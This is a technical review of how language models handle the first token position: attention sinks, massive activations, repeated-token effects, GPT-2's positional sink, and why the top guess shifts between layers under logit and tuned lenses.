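Researchers still disagree about how an MLP recognises the mark. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani et al., 2026) proposes that the critical MLP measures how well its input $x$ aligns with one direction, $s$, and adds roughly $\lambda(s\cdot x)^2$ to a few coordinates, where $\lambda$ is very large. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this formula relies on a simplification that is valid for only a few models, and that a single coordinate of the MLP's input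 controls the outcome. The two proposals would coincide if $s$ lay along that coordinate.

The number of layers involved also varies. Sun and colleagues locate the critical MLP in the second layer of Llama 2 7B but in the seventh layer of Qwen3 8B, so Peng and colleagues' two-layer account describes particular Llama models rather than all models with rotary position embeddings. Mistral 7B is another exception, because its sink almost disappears without the start token. This suggests that the sink depends on that token's embedding rather than on the mask.

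### A run of identical tokens imitates the first

If averaging distinguishes later tokens from the first, a sequence in which averaging has no effect should confuse the model. A sequence consisting of one repeated token does exactly that. All its value vectors in the first layer are equal, and any weighted average of equal vectors is that same vector. The attention output at position 4 of "the the the the" is therefore the same as at position 1. The MLP then receives the same input, so the argument repeats at every layer:

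$$h_\ell(1)=h_\ell(2)=\dots=h_\ell(T)\quad\text{for every layer }\ell .$$

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* proves this for models with rotary encoding, other position encodings that alter only attention scores, or no position encoding. The prediction at position 4 then matches the one at position 1, so such a model cannot count the repetitions. The paper also reports the share of heads that give the first position more than 30 per cent of attention on average. In Llama 2 7B, this share fell from 92 per cent on ordinary text to zero on repeated tokens, because every position had the same sink-like state and attention no longer concentrated on one of them.

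The equality is exact only when the run starts at position 1. Yona and colleagues prove a limiting version for a run that follows other text. Suppose a prompt has $k$ tokens followed by $n$ copies of one token, and all attention scores lie between $-B$ and $B$. At the last copy, the weight on the prompt is at most

$$\frac{k}{n}\,e^{2B},$$

which shrinks to zero as the run grows. The output approaches the repeated token's own value vector, just as if that token stood alone. With a five-token prompt, 500 copies and equal scores, the prompt keeps about 1 per cent of the weight. If its tokens score 3 points higher than the copies, it keeps 17 per cent.

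Yona and colleagues checked this in Llama 2 by repeating "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla" 500 times after a start token and a short prefix. The first attention layer's output approached its output for the same word on its own. They also counted how many repetitions it took to create a sink in four models:

| Model | Repetitions |
|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 |
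| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 |

This helps to explain a known failure in which a model asked to repeat a word drifts into unrelated text. Llama 1, for example, went from repeating "poem" to describing the United States in the nineteenth century. To fix this, Yona and colleagues recorded the main sink neuron's activation at the second input token, where it has an ordinary value, and set the neuron to that value at all later positions, so that only the first position could trigger it. The change stopped the drift in their examples and moved scores on five standard benchmarks by less than two points in the three models they tested.

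Repeating a token doesn't always create a sink. In Llama 2, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" didn't, and Yona and colleagues report that the detailed behaviour of the first attention layer was unique to that model. But a much shorter run can worsen predictions when it starts at position 1. Peng and colleagues found that giving Llama 3.2 1B eight copies of the first word instead of one, with no start token, raised the loss on the rest of the text from 3.32 to 3.66.

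### GPT-2 has an explicit label

GPT-2 adds a different learned vector at every position, so it doesn't have to infer which token is first. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced how the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, uses the first position's vector to create its attention sink.

GPT-2 also adds a learned constant, the *query bias* $b$, to every query in a head. If $\tilde q_t$ is the query before this addition, the attention score splits into two parts:

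$$q_t\cdot k_j=\tilde q_t\cdot k_j+b\cdot k_j .$$

The second part does not depend on $t$, so it raises or lowers attention to position $j$ equally from every position. It is unusually large for $j=1$. The first layer's MLP turns the position vector $p_1$ into a signal, approximately $p_1+\mathrm{MLP}(p_1)$, with extreme values in three coordinates. The key matrices and query biases of later layers are especially sensitive to those coordinates.

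Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each part of this explanation by changing the model while it processed 300 inputs of 40 tokens each, divided equally between ordinary sentences, mathematics problems and code. They measured the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of each input to position 1 in layers 4 to 11. This average would be about 0.034 if each token attended equally to all the tokens available to it.

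| Change | Weight on position 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Replace the first position vector with the second | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
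| Zero the key weights at the three coordinates | 0.367 |
| Zero the key weights at three random coordinates | 0.563 |

Replacing the first token's position vector removes the attention sink, but the token's identity hardly matters. Swapping the raw vectors after the first MLP has almost no effect, so later layers rely on the processed signal. This explanation is incomplete because, even without query biases, position 1 still receives about seven times as much attention as it would if attention were spread equally. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other, unidentified components must contribute.

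### Learned and rotary encodings compared

Repeated tokens show the difference between the two kinds of model. In GPT-2 XL, the position vectors still distinguish the copies, and 62 per cent of heads keep a sink at position 1 on a sequence of identical tokens. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* swapped the vectors of positions 1 and 5 in such sequences, and the share at position 1 fell to 1 per cent while the share at position 5 rose to 58 per cent. The sink in GPT-2 therefore follows the position vector. A rotary model has no corresponding vector to swap, so Li and colleagues had to change the mask or the attention output to create a sink elsewhere.

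GPT-2 may still use the effect of the first token attending only to itself. Even with every position vector removed, position 1 received about three times an equal share of attention. This remaining excess could come from the causal mask, but removing the vectors also puts the model in a condition that never occurred in training. Applying Li and colleagues' mask test to GPT-2 would help settle the question. If a new sink appeared at position 11 with that position's own vector still in place, it would mean that GPT-2 uses other signals besides the position vector.

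## Why does the first position's hidden state grow so large?

Once a model has detected its first position, one or two early layers write a few enormous numbers into the hidden state there. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these numbers *massive activations* in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, defining them as coordinates whose magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In most current models, these activations help make the first position an attention sink, and predictions at later positions depend on them.

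### A few coordinates reach the thousands

The table gives the largest magnitudes that Sun, Chen and colleagues found in one layer of three models, across all positions of an input.

| Model | Largest | Second | Third | Fourth | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51 | 51 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,015 | 468 | 0.3 |

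For a short sentence, the hidden states at one layer of Llama 2 7B contain about 40,000 values, and at most four of them are massive. These occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of the 4,096. Both coordinates have massive values at position 1 and at the first full stop or line break. The four values form two pairs, and the ratio within each pair is almost the same (1.69 and 1.68), so each pair probably belongs to one token. Llama 2 13B and GPT-2 have massive activations only at position 1. Mixtral also has them at other delimiters and at words such as "and" and "of".

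Newer models have outliers of similar size. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters from scratch, and its outliers reached 3,818. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the values jump several hundredfold in a single layer. Their main example is Qwen3 4B, which has no start token.

Some models also have coordinates that are fairly large at every position. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found this in GPT-2 Medium, where the most extreme values were still at position 1. In Llama 2, Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 coordinates in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model that were large at many positions, but none of them held a massive activation.

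### An early layer writes the outlier and a late layer cancels it

The outlier usually comes from an MLP. In Llama and Qwen models, the MLP multiplies two projections of its input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that, for a few internal units of the critical MLP in Llama 2 7B, the two projections point in almost the same direction. Their product therefore gives the squared term in the formula described earlier, and unusually large output weights carry it into a few fixed coordinates.

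Shi and colleagues add that the normalisation before this MLP contributes to the outlier, though the MLP is still the main source. The normalisation's learned scales vary across coordinates, and in the seventh layer of Qwen3 4B the first token's hidden state is concentrated in the coordinates with large scales.

However, the outliers can form without a gated MLP. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with a single linear layer in place of each MLP, or with attention layers only, the outliers grew gradually over several layers and reached about 650.

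Layers add to the hidden state, so a large value persists until another layer subtracts it. The middle layers' contributions to these coordinates are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the outlier. Near the end of the network, one or more layers cancel the outlier by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. Sun, Canziani and colleagues count attention parts and MLPs separately, so the next table converts their results into layer numbers.

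| Model | Layers | Outlier written in | Outlier removed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 4 | 39 and 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports this cancellation, in a model where layers 4 and 39 write values of opposite sign to the same coordinate. In Llama 3 8B, the outlier lasts until the final layer's MLP.

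### Almost any first token produces the same state

Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each vocabulary item at position 1 and checked whether it developed a massive activation. In Qwen3 8B, 151,830 of 151,936 items did, and the share was above 98 per cent in all seven models they tested. Most exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had barely changed from their initial values.

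The size of the outlier also varies little between texts. Over 100 sequences, the largest massive activation in Llama 2 13B averaged −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6, about 1 per cent of the mean's size. In Llama 2 7B, the standard deviation was 5.5 per cent of the mean's size. Ordinary coordinates varied far more relative to their means. A typical one averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

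The hidden state's direction is equally stable. Shi and colleagues gave Qwen3 4B inputs from several tasks and compared the hidden states at position 1. After the seventh layer, their length and direction varied little between inputs or through the middle layers. Qwen3 has no start token, so a shared first token can't explain this.

Mistral 7B is less regular. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that when the text has no start token, the model's outlier appears at the first full stop rather than at position 1. Adding a start token at position 1 moves the outlier there, while inserting one after the full stop produces outliers at both the full stop and the start token. The two reports disagree about the first token, since Sun, Chen and colleagues also left out the start token but list the first token among the places where Mistral 7B has massive activations.

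The hidden state still reflects the first token's identity, even though its direction is nearly fixed. The ordinary coordinates differ from one first token to another, but they are tiny compared with the outlier.

### How normalisation turns the outlier into a sink

Each layer normalises the hidden state before computing queries, keys and values. We estimate the effect by taking the measured outliers for Llama 2 7B, assuming that every other coordinate has magnitude 0.5, and dividing by the root mean square. This leaves out the learned scales.

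| Hidden state | Larger outlier | Smaller outlier | Other coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, before | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.5 |
| First pair, after | 55.1 | 32.5 | 0.01 |
| Second pair, before | 802 | 477 | 0.5 |
| Second pair, after | 55.0 | 32.7 | 0.03 |
| No outlier, before | – | – | 0.5 |
| No outlier, after | – | – | 1 |

The first pair is more than three times as large as the second, but normalisation gives nearly the same vector for both. In both vectors, almost all coordinates other than the two outliers are close to zero. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured this convergence in Llama 2 7B. The hidden states of tokens that would develop outliers varied before the critical MLP, but their cosine similarity approached 1 after it.

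A head computes each key by multiplying the normalised hidden state by the head's key matrix. If only two coordinates of the first position's hidden state matter, its key is approximately a fixed combination of two rows of that matrix. This key is therefore almost the same for every text, so training can adjust the head's queries to align with it.

The alignment matters more than the length of the key. An attention score is proportional to

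$$\|q_t\|\,\|k_1\|\cos(q_t,k_1).$$

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that the first token's keys in Llama 3 8B are much shorter than average, but the cosine between query and key is large enough to compensate. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that attention scores in several models were mostly negative for ordinary tokens and slightly positive for tokens with massive activations. If 100 ordinary tokens each have a score of −4, a sink with a score of only 1 receives about 60 per cent of the attention.

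Sun, Canziani and colleagues also varied the number of coordinates in each head's queries and keys. The share of heads with a sink rose from 4 per cent with 8 coordinates to 46 per cent with 128. They argue that small heads have too few coordinates to keep the sink's key separate from the other keys.

The sink's value vector is short, so a head that attends to it makes only a small update. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues give an example from the first layer of Gemma 7B in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025). One head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token has the shortest, so the head makes a substantial update only when the previous token is an apostrophe.

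### Later positions depend on the outlier

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested how much the model depends on these massive activations by editing them in the layer where they first appear and letting the rest of the model run normally. In Llama 2 13B, setting them to zero raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729 and lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 72 to 38 per cent. Setting the same number of ordinary coordinates to zero did not reduce performance.

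In Llama 2 13B, massive activations occur only at position 1, and they can affect other positions only through attention. One bad prediction at position 1 could not increase perplexity this much over a long text, so most of the damage must have occurred later in the sequence.

Replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 sequences left perplexity at 4.88 and changed accuracy by only 0.02 points. Later positions therefore depend on the large values but not on their small differences between texts. The experiment doesn't establish why the outlier develops, because the model had already learned to use it, and a model trained without one might do just as well.

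### A place for unneeded attention

One explanation is that sinks develop to absorb a head's attention when no token is relevant to that head. If so, a model that can reduce a head's output directly should not need a sink.

Experiments support this prediction. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, whose weights don't have to sum to 1, and found no sinks in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Sun, Canziani and colleagues kept softmax but gave each head a gate that could scale down its output according to the current hidden state. The share of heads with a sink fell from 46 to 6 per cent, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. A gate that was the same for every input left the share at 41 per cent. The sink therefore seems to let a head switch off in some contexts and not in others.

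### A learned bias

Sun, Chen and colleagues propose a different purpose: the sink supplies a constant that the attention part would otherwise lack. They split each head's output into the contribution from the set of sink tokens, $C$, and the contribution from all others:

$$o_t=\sum_{j\in C}a_{tj}v_j+\sum_{j\notin C}a_{tj}v_j .$$

In Llama 2 7B, the first sum was nearly identical across different positions and texts. It therefore acts like a bias, a fixed vector that a layer adds regardless of its input. The first position is a convenient place to store this vector because every later position can attend to it. Full stops may also be suitable because they carry little meaning for the outlier to obscure.

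To test this, Sun, Chen and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models in which each head had an extra learned key $k'$ and value $v'$, separate from the text. A head could attend to this pair as if it were another token. These models did not develop massive activations, and they reached the same validation perplexity as standard GPT-2. The heads gave most of their attention to the extra pair, even in the first layer.

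Simpler changes did not remove the massive activations. One version fixed the extra key and value at zero, which gives a head somewhere to put surplus attention without adding anything. In another, each head always added a learned value vector but had no extra key. Because the first version failed, surplus attention alone probably does not explain the massive activations, and the model seems to benefit from a learnable key as well. These were small models trained on about 2 billion tokens, so the result may not hold at larger scales.

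The two accounts agree on much of the mechanism. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* also compares the first token to a bias, but one that mainly affects the attention scores and contributes little through its value. The accounts disagree about whether the small constant update is useful in itself. The experiment with an extra key and value does not settle this, because it supplied both together.

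### Protection against over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues suggest why models might limit their attention heads' updates. Attention averages information from different tokens, and repeated averaging can make their hidden states too similar to distinguish. An attention sink at the first position slows this process because that position receives no information from later tokens, so attending to it cannot spread a change in a later token to other positions.

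They measure mixing by how much a small change to the embedding at position $i$ alters the final hidden state at position $j$. Leaving out some effects of the change on the attention weights themselves, they derive the bound

$$\left\|\frac{\partial h_L(j)}{\partial h_0(i)}\right\|\le C_{\max}^{L}\sum_{\text{paths }i\to j}\bar a^{(L)}\cdots\bar a^{(1)} .$$

$C_{\max}$ limits how much any one layer can magnify a change. Each factor $\bar a$ combines the heads' attention weights for one step of a path, with an extra term when the path stays at the same position. If 100 positions share a head's attention equally, each receives 1 per cent. If the sink receives 80 per cent, each of the others receives about 0.2 per cent. A path that moves between ordinary positions three times then has about 120 times less weight than it would if attention were shared equally.

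Barbero and colleagues tested the idea in Gemma 7B, with and without the start token. They changed a single word, for example from "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the hidden states moved at each layer and position. Without the start token, the change affected the other hidden states much more, and attention spread more evenly over the text.

This is good evidence that the sink limits mixing in Gemma 7B, but weaker evidence that sinks develop for that purpose. Removing the start token also gives the model unfamiliar input, which could disrupt attention for other reasons.

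The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts. Barbero and colleagues report that their tests confirmed both predictions, and that 80 per cent of heads in Llama 3.1 405B form strong sinks. But Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that maximum context length had almost no effect. The share of heads with a sink was 42 per cent at a maximum of 256 tokens and 46 per cent at both 1,024 and 4,096. When they counted the loss only at positions with at least 1,024 tokens of context, the share fell to 13 per cent. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby text. Protection against over-mixing may therefore be a benefit of sinks but not the main reason they form.

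### Sinks and massive activations can be separated

If normalisation turns the outlier into a sink, changing the normalisation should change both the outlier and the sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training versions of their 7B model, with the following results.

| Change | Largest activation | Heads with a sink | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 46% | 10.1 |
| Also normalise the output of each attention part and MLP | 520 | 45% | 9.8 |
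| As above, but normalise inputs only for queries and keys | 92 | 42% | 10.0 |
| Replace normalisation with a bounded function of each coordinate | 153 | 61% | 10.0 |
| Turn off weight decay | 12,275 | 34% | 10.4 |
| Count the loss only from 1,024 tokens of context on | 38,470 | 13% | 10.1 |

The three changes to normalisation greatly reduced the outlier but left many sinks, while the last two produced larger outliers and fewer sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore consider massive activations a by-product of the usual architecture. In their view, models use these activations to create sinks but do not need them to do so.

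*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) disagrees, reporting an architectural test that favours a functional role. It also separates the outlier's size from its role. That distinction may narrow the disagreement, since a model that normalises each part's output could preserve the role with much smaller values.

*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, the largest jump in the outlier comes two layers before the largest jump in attention to the start token. In Pythia it comes one layer before, and in Llama both jumps occur in the same layer.

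*Before Attention Sinks Form* (Yang and Song, 2026) reports that the sink formed before the outlier for some prompts in Qwen3. Yang and Song counted a sink as formed once at least half of a layer's heads gave the first position more than 30 per cent of their attention on average. The sink formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for the other 40, while the outlier appeared at layer 6 for all 50. The outlier therefore cannot have caused the 10 early sinks, and some other feature of the hidden states must have produced them. Some of these sinks may not have lasted, since Yang and Song note that a sink can fade after it first appears.

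### What information does the sink carry?

A start token's hidden state is the same for every text, so it carries no information about what follows. Without a start token, the first position can carry information about the first word, but the outlier leaves little of that information for attention to use in the middle layers. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore compare this nearly constant state to an extra set of model parameters.

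Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, tried to make the sink more informative without retraining. In one layer, they let the start token attend to the whole prompt while the model processes it, and kept the usual mask for all other tokens. In four models that process images and text, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points compared with the same step-by-step prompting without the change. These gains are modest given standard deviations of about 1 point. The start token also received less attention afterwards, and the prompt itself received more.

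Later layers can therefore use information placed in the sink, but this doesn't mean the sink normally contains any. Zhu and colleagues also cite OutRo, an earlier method whose developers ran tests with video and sound and found that relaxing the mask alone brought only marginal gains.

The fixed state may slightly hurt performance. Shi and colleagues partly masked the coordinates that keep its direction rigid, which weakened the attention sinks without removing them. With this masking, a fine-tuned Qwen3 4B scored higher on all five benchmarks they tested, but by less than 1 point on each.

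### Training gives the first position two jobs

The hidden state at position 1 affects the prediction of token 2 and, through attention, every later prediction. If $\mathcal L_t$ is the loss on the prediction made at position $t$, the training signal for that hidden state is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial h_\ell(1)}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L_1}{\partial h_\ell(1)}+\sum_{t\ge2}\frac{\partial\mathcal L_t}{\partial h_\ell(1)} .$$

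Only the first term rewards a good prediction of token 2, while the others reward whatever helps later positions, including a state that works well as a sink. The number of terms does not determine their relative strength, but the damage from zeroing the outlier indicates how much later predictions can depend on it.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues' experiment with long contexts gives more direct evidence. When they excluded the early positions from the loss, the model was not trained to predict token 2 from position 1. Its largest activation was still ten times that of the standard model, so the outlier cannot exist only to make that prediction. Sun, Chen and colleagues likewise left the prediction at an added sink token out of the loss for one of their GPT-2 models, which meant that position's output did not have to be a sensible prediction.

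In ordinary training, the first position has to do both jobs, and the outlier leaves few layers to process the first token's identity. In Llama 2 7B, layers 3 to 31 receive almost the same normalised input at position 1 for nearly every first token, so their updates should also be nearly the same. Information about the token can remain in the ordinary coordinates, but only layers 1, 2 and 32 receive it at its usual scale. In Qwen3 14B, the attention part of the final layer removes the outlier, so only that layer's MLP remains before the prediction.

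## Why does the leading guess change between layers when context is short?

The top guess can keep changing between layers even when the hidden state has no outlier. If the first few tokens leave many continuations plausible, several candidates may have almost the same probability, and a tiny update can reorder them. This can happen at any early position, and later in a text wherever the next token is hard to predict.

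### Small margins between candidates

Because of the softmax, the difference between two logits depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$z_a-z_b=\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}.$$

The *margin* is the difference in score between the top candidate $a$ and the runner-up $b$. The runner-up takes the lead when a layer raises its score relative to $a$'s by more than the margin.

Suppose the top two candidates have probabilities of 4.0 and 3.8 per cent, so their logits differ by 0.05. If the next layer lowers the first logit by 0.05 and raises the second by 0.05, the difference shifts by 0.1 and the candidates swap places. If they had started at 80 and 5 per cent, their logits would have differed by 2.8, and the same update would have kept their order, at 79.0 and 5.5 per cent.

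The KL divergence between the distributions before and after the update is 0.00014 bits in the first case and 0.00053 bits in the second. The first update changes the distribution less, but a grid of top guesses would show a new word only in that case.

Layers may shift logits by much more than 0.1. If the shift were normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the runner-up would take the lead 48% of the time in the first case and 0.3% of the time in the second.

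Short context makes small margins more likely but doesn't guarantee them, because margin and entropy measure different things. After the first "Mr." in the Dursley and Wonka dataset, the entropy is only 1 bit, but the two names are tied, so the margin is zero. If one token instead has a probability of 10 per cent and 900 others have 0.1 per cent each, the entropy is 9.3 bits, but the margin is 4.6 and the top guess is unlikely to change.

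### Four measures of instability

Researchers can measure instability by counting how often the top guess changes between layers, tracking the rank of the final guess at each layer, computing each layer's KL divergence from the final output, or finding the prediction depth. These measures can give very different results when the distribution is flat.

The two examples can be compared in a hypothetical 12-layer model. In each example, the two candidates become the top two at layer 6. Each later layer shifts the difference between their logits by 0.1, first against the leading candidate and then back in its favor, so the same candidate leads at layers 6 and 12.

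| Measure, from layer 6 on | 4.0% and 3.8% | 80% and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Changes of the top guess | 6 | 0 |
| Worst rank of the final guess | 2 | 1 |
| Largest KL divergence from the final output | 0.00014 bits | 0.00053 bits |
| Prediction depth | 12 | 6 |

The flat distribution looks very unstable if we count changes in the leading guess, and a single swap in the last layer is enough to give it the greatest possible prediction depth. But the KL divergence is tiny, because the probabilities barely changed.

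The rank of the final guess is more informative here because it never falls below 2, but rank also becomes unreliable when many candidates have similar probabilities. If 20 tokens have probabilities between 3.5 and 4.0 per cent, lowering the leader's logit by 0.14 can move it from first place to twentieth, even though the KL divergence between the distributions before and after the change is only about 0.0005 bits.

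Comparing longer lists of candidates reduces the problem. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) measures how much each layer's ten most likely tokens overlap with the final layer's ten. A swap between first and second place doesn't change this overlap, but if 20 tokens were nearly tied, they could still move in and out of the top ten.

The top guess can also stay the same when the distribution changes a lot. For this reason, *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), a study of protein language models, reports both agreement on the top guess and KL divergence. If the leading token rises from 40 to 80 per cent while the others shrink in proportion, the top guess doesn't change, but the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.48 bits. That is more than 3,000 times the divergence in the swap between 4.0 and 3.8 per cent.

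### Early layers favour frequent tokens

Swaps between close candidates explain some of the changes, but many early guesses differ from the final one for another reason. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut Wikipedia paragraphs at random points, had each model predict the next token and grouped each layer's top guess by how common the guessed token is.

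The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text. In Pythia 6.9B, they accounted for more than 75 per cent of the top guesses after the first layer but only about a third of the final ones. When the first layer's top guess was one of these ten tokens, the final guess was different about 80 per cent of the time. When it was a token outside the 1,000 most common, it almost always changed in later layers.

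Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the information available at each layer. Early hidden states have passed through few rounds of attention, so they contain little context, and the model retrieves much of its factual knowledge later, in the middle layers. With so little information, the best guess at an early layer is a token that is common in text generally.

At the first position, no layer can bring in information from another token, but later layers can still improve the guess by working out what usually follows the first token. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) found a similar progression during training, with models first predicting from overall token frequencies and later moving towards the frequencies of token pairs. Their finding doesn't establish that a trained model goes through the same stages from layer to layer.

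The preference for frequent tokens also depends on the lens. When Gupta and colleagues used the logit lens, tokens outside the 1,000 most common dominated the early guesses. They attribute this to the logit lens failing to decode early hidden states and to the large number of rare tokens. Their result may help explain why, according to *interpreting GPT*, GPT-2's very early guesses are often naive and context-free, but "just as often they're weird nonsense" such as "Garland".

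Gupta and colleagues also checked whether the tuned lens itself creates the preference for frequent tokens. Averaged over many inputs, its probabilities for these tokens matched those in the final output, so it did not inflate them. But a tuned lens would pass this check even if the hidden state contained nothing useful. It would then minimize its training loss by always predicting the average of all final distributions, which has a common token at the top. When the early guess is a frequent token, the lens may simply have extracted little from the hidden state, and the model may not have made a provisional guess at all.

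In a second check, they retrained the lens for Pythia 6.9B with "the" contributing 1,000 times less to the training loss. "The" was still the second most common top guess in the early layers. The lens is therefore unlikely to be biased towards "the" in particular, but it could still be biased towards frequent tokens in general. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) found that a single direction in the unembedding approximately encodes the frequencies of all tokens, in Pythia and three other model families. A lens that learned to favour other common tokens by moving hidden states along this direction would also favour "the".

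### Frequency matters more when context is short

Liu and colleagues used this direction to measure how much a model's final prediction relies on token frequency. If $f(v)$ is the frequency of token $v$, they write the prediction as

$$p(v)\propto f(v)^{\lambda}\,L(v),$$

where $L(v)$ is the contribution of the context. At $\lambda=1$ frequency has its full weight, and at $\lambda=0$ it has none.

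In the Llama models, $\lambda$, measured at every position in 200 Wikipedia passages, was high at the start, fell quickly as context accumulated and then levelled off. When the tokens of each passage were shuffled, $\lambda$ stayed high throughout, so the decline does not come from position alone. Joining two unrelated articles at position 100 or 200 made $\lambda$ jump at the join and then fall again. A lack of useful context can therefore push predictions back towards common tokens even far from the first position.

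The formula also shows how a small change in $\lambda$ can change the top guess. The difference between two logits is

$$z_a-z_b=\lambda\ln\frac{f(a)}{f(b)}+\ln\frac{L(a)}{L(b)}.$$

If $a$ is 100 times as common as $b$, lowering $\lambda$ by 0.1 shifts the difference by 0.46 in favour of $b$, which is about nine times the gap in log probability between candidates at 4.0 and 3.8 per cent.

Liu and colleagues give an example from a school mathematics problem. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct ranked a comma above "invited", which had a probability of 16 per cent, and then left the host of a party out of its count. Reducing $\lambda$ to 65 per cent of its value put "invited" first and led to the correct answer.

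In these measurements, which cover only the final output, frequency matters more when context is short. Gupta and colleagues found that it matters more in early layers. Neither study establishes how the two effects combine, and they could work against each other. At the first position, the final prediction may be a common token such as a comma or "the", in which case an early guess based on frequency is already correct. Determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 in Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, compared with about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. With short context, the leading guess might therefore switch often between close candidates in some cases and settle early in others.

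### When does a guess settle?

Prediction depth is the layer at which the top guess settles, and it depends on the lens used to read the guesses. Belrose and colleagues tested whether it tracks the difficulty of multiple-choice questions, which they measured by how late in training Pythia 12B's answer stopped changing. With the tuned lens, questions the model learned later also tended to settle in later layers. The rank correlation was positive in all 11 tasks listed, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, it was negative in two of them.

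In *Lexical Reference Frames*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference between methods. They read a hidden state by passing it through the model's own remaining layers while limiting how often information can move between positions. With one round of attention to earlier tokens, the readings in SmolLM3 3B agreed with the model's top guess over the final 82 per cent of the layers on average. The lenses they tested, which did not include the tuned lens, agreed with it over at most the final 11 per cent. In a 36-layer model, that is about 30 layers compared with 4.

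At the first position, the remaining layers use only the token's own hidden state, so running them exactly from any layer would recover the final prediction. Changes in a lens's top guess there reflect how the model transforms that state or how well the lens decodes it, not new context.

Models also differ even with the same lens. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) applied the logit lens to text generated by six open models. In most of the models, tokens settled in late layers, although the exact layer varied between tokens and models. All these tokens followed a prompt, so guesses can settle late even with plenty of context.

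The right word can take the lead late even when the context leaves little doubt about it. In an example from *interpreting GPT*, the phrase "when people say plasma" occurs twice, and the second "plasma" is easy to predict from the first. GPT-2 predicted it correctly, but "plasma" became the leading guess only in the very last layers because the earlier word was difficult to retrieve.

Conversely, a short context can be enough for an early and confident prediction when it identifies a famous sentence. Belrose and colleagues plot Pythia 12B's readings for the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. The readings become very confident in early layers after "It was the best of times", which suggests that the model has partly memorised the text.

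Another plot in the same paper colours each token in the abstract of OpenAI's GPT-4 report by its prediction depth in Pythia 12B. Because the plot covers only one passage, we can't use it to separate the effect of a token's position from the effect of the words around it.

Studies that deliberately vary the context have mostly used longer inputs. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* (Kongmanee, 2025) applies the logit lens to questions about sets of documents. For correct answers, Kongmanee recorded the layer where the right token first became the top guess and the layer from which it remained the top guess. The gap between these layers was smaller when the relevant document came at the beginning or end of the input than when it was in the middle. The location of useful information can therefore affect how many layers a guess takes to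 settle, but we can't infer from this result what happens when the input has only one or two tokens.

Gupta and colleagues found that when Pythia 6.9B recalled a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the tokens first reached the top rank at around layers 27, 20 and 12, respectively. The first token took the most layers even though the whole question preceded it. Each answer token makes the next one easier to predict, because much less remains to be decided once the model has produced "New".

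### How to separate short context from the first position

We found no study that measures layer-to-layer change separately at each position. Gu and colleagues plot the KL divergence from the final output at each layer but do not separate the positions, so their plot cannot show whether predictions near the start behave differently. Gupta and colleagues include some inputs of only two or three words, but they pool inputs of different lengths and include no single-token inputs.

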